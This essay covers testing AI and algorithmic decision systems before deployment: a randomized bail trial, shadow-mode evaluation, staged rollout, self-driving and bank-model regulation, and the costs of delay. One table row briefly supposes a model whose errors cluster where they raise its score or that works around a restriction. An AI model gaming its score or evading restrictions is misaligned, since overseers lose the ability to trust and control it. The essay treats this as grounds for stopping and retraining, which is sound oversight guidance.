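The study was designed to compare three ways of deciding: the judge alone, the judge with the algorithm, and the algorithm alone. An error meant either giving a signature bond to someone who then committed a new crime, or setting cash bail for someone who wouldn't have committed one if given a signature bond. The second kind of error can't be observed directly, because no one sees what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. This is the problem of selective labels. Random assignment still lets researchers measure the difference in errors between the first two arrangements, as an invented example shows.

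| Per 1,000 cases | Judge alone | Judge with algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 160 | 150 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 540 | 530 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 320 |

The two groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 10 fewer of them with the algorithm, 10 more must receive unnecessary cash bail. The judge also gives signature bonds to 10 fewer people who go on to offend, so the total number of errors is unchanged. This comparison doesn't require knowing how many of the 300 or 320 people given cash bail would have offended.

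In the actual trial, the judge went against the algorithm in just over 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, but the judge's error rate didn't change significantly. A team that treated higher agreement as success would have wrongly concluded that the recommendations had helped.

The algorithm did not decide any group of cases alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. The range was narrow enough to be useful because in most disagreements the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, so the outcome was visible. Following the algorithm would have substantially increased unnecessary cash bail without significantly changing the number of people who received signature bonds and then committed crimes.

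Whether that makes the algorithm worse depends partly on values. The judge alone clearly did better if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime after a signature bond. At that ratio, someone using the threshold formula would set cash bail only if the risk of a new crime were above 64%. Many people would consider a new crime the worse mistake, and for them the result is inconclusive. The algorithm didn't clearly do better at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

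The researchers also looked for cases when the judge should see the recommendation. The best rule they found showed it only for people with high scores and a warning for violence, and lowered the error rate by about one percentage point. They also gave the same inputs to Llama 3, an older language model, and it was also harsher than the judge. That result is little evidence about current models, or about a model with access to the full file.

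These are interim results covering about 40% of the trial's cases. They seem to conflict with Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that an algorithm could have improved on judges' decisions in New York. However, that study used a model trained on hundreds of thousands of local cases, while the Public Safety Assessment is a simple score. The errors differ too. The trial's design is easier to generalise than its results. A hospital or bank could randomise who sees the advice, log the model's recommendation in every case, and get all three comparisons from one study.

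### What each pattern of results justifies

The team should decide what it will do about each likely result before the shadow run begins.

| Pattern in the log | What it justifies |
|---|---|
| Errors cluster where they raise the model's score, or the model works around a restriction | Stop, find the cause and retrain. Blocking only the cases that reviewers noticed could leave the tendency in place |
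| Errors have a cause that engineers can identify, such as a file format | Fix it and rerun on new cases |
| The model ranks risk well, but its cut-off doesn't match the organisation's agreed threshold | Change the cut-off, recalculate the results from the logged scores, and confirm them on new cases |
| Both sides estimate the same risk, but nobody has agreed on a threshold | Take the choice to the people responsible and those affected, such as clinicians and patients, before tuning the model |
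| The model's errors are no more frequent or serious than people's, including where the two agree | Go on to the next stage |
| The cases that matter are too few, or their outcomes are hidden | Collect the missing evidence, for example by reviewing more agreements or approving some applicants at random |

Most logs will contain several of these patterns. A sign of misalignment should outweigh a good average, because the average covers only situations where people kept control. Other problems may affect one group of cases and leave the rest usable. For example, a team with the Cedars-Sinai results might reasonably start with urinary symptoms, where the AI's lead was largest.

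The stage after shadow mode should give the model only a little more influence and test something that shadow mode couldn't. It doesn't have to automate the decisions.

### Stages after the shadow run

| Stage | What it newly tests |
|---|---|
| Staff see the advice | Whether they understand it, follow it when it is wrong, or ignore it |
| Staff see the advice in randomly chosen cases | Whether it improves decisions and outcomes |
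| The model acts within limits, and people can reverse its decisions | How it handles the results of its own actions |
| Wider release, with some cases still decided by people | Rare failures, new kinds of case and people's adaptation |

The first stage can be small. Yousef and colleagues cite a study in which three pathologists looked for cancer in 167 slides. With AI, they caught 93.2% of cases on average and took 58 seconds per slide, compared with 81.2% and 129 seconds without it. The gain in detection could have been chance (*p* = 0.09), and reviewing slides is only part of producing a report. Such a study can reveal a confusing display or excessive trust in the AI, but it's usually too small to show that patients benefit.

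Randomised use requires many more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious errors from 5% to 4%, a hospital would need about 6,700 cases with the advice and 6,700 without it. It also has to choose whether to randomise by case, ward or doctor. Doctors who learn from the advice may apply the lesson to cases where they don't see the advice, as the nurse practitioner in Toronto may have done. Randomising by ward or doctor reduces this problem but requires more cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues included only first arrests, partly to limit the influence of one case on another.

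In the third stage, the team should begin with decisions that are easy to undo. An insurer could let the model send inspectors and close claims under $500 on its own, with a person able to reopen those claims for 30 days. The insurer might still have staff decide whether to refuse large claims, because a family that can't afford repairs may not be able to wait for an appeal.

When a person reverses the model's decision, the team can't see what that decision would have caused, just as it can't when a driver takes over from a self-driving car. Reversals also happen only when somebody notices a problem, so the team still needs to review a random sample of the decisions that weren't reversed. It should also test the off switch before it has to use it.

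Before a wider release, the team can write down how often it expects each kind of failure and check those forecasts afterwards, as OpenAI did with its replayed conversations. Leaving a random 5% of cases with people keeps a comparison group after everyone else has adapted to the model. If the staff lose their skills, however, the comparison will make the model look better than it is.

### Driving permits and bank guidance

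California already requires a sequence like this for self-driving cars. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out three steps: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. In each testing phase, a company must complete 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones. It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, locations, speed or weather conditions, so it can respond to a problem without ending the programme.

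The mileage for light vehicles can't establish that a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver. Tesla's head of self-driving has said that human drivers average about 700,000 miles between collisions. If so, a car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 49% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a collision. Over 500,000 miles, it would average about seven collisions. Most of the assurance for cars therefore has to come from the safety case and simulation.

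American bank regulators take a looser approach. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced guidance from 2011. In most cases, the regulators expect banks to validate a model before its first use. They also expect banks to compare its outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring it. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, they suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

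The new guidance is not binding and is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), it also drops detailed discussion of parallel outcomes analysis and override analysis. The first compares an old and a revised model against actual outcomes, and the second examines cases where staff overruled a model. Banks can still do both, but they now have less official advice on how.

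The April guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that assesses loans. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) gave its bank examiners a separate framework for such systems, which it calls "super intelligence". The framework bases controls on the consequences of failure and the system's authority, not on its sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

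Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework distinguishes between people approving each action beforehand and people monitoring the system and being able to intervene. The choice can depend on whether an action is reversible and how many actions there are. This distinction resembles the step from showing people a model's advice to giving the model limited authority. The framework creates no new requirements for banks.

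### The cost of waiting

Keeping a model in shadow mode does harm if the model makes better decisions than the people. If Waymo had kept its robotaxi software in shadow mode, people would have driven the same miles and probably had many more serious crashes.

Suppose a hospital has 3,000 relevant cases a month and its staff make a serious error in 1% of them. After a good shadow run, the team thinks there is an 80% chance that using the model would reduce the rate to 0.6%, and a 20% chance that some unforeseen effect would raise it to 2%. Using the model everywhere would either prevent 12 errors a month or cause 30 more. A three-month trial with the model in half the cases would easily show which, since the team could expect about 27 errors in 4,500 cases if the rate were 0.6% and 90 if it were 2%.

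| Policy over two years | Expected serious errors avoided |
|---|---|
| Use the model everywhere at once and never check | 86 |
| Run the three-month trial, then follow its result | 207 |
| Spend another year in shadow mode, then run the trial | 92 |

The extra year adds about 115 serious errors, unless it helps the team find and fix the unforeseen effect. If that effect comes from how staff use the advice, more shadow data won't reveal it. To avoid prolonging the shadow run without good reason, a team can set an end date and state in advance what evidence would justify extending it.

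The calculation changes if the model could do something much worse than an ordinary error. If each month carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event as harmful as 10,000 serious errors, the expected harm would equal 10 serious errors a month, which would cancel most of the 12 that a better model would prevent. A hospital could not rule out such an event from its own shadow log, but it could make one much less likely by letting the model recommend doses without giving it access to the pumps.
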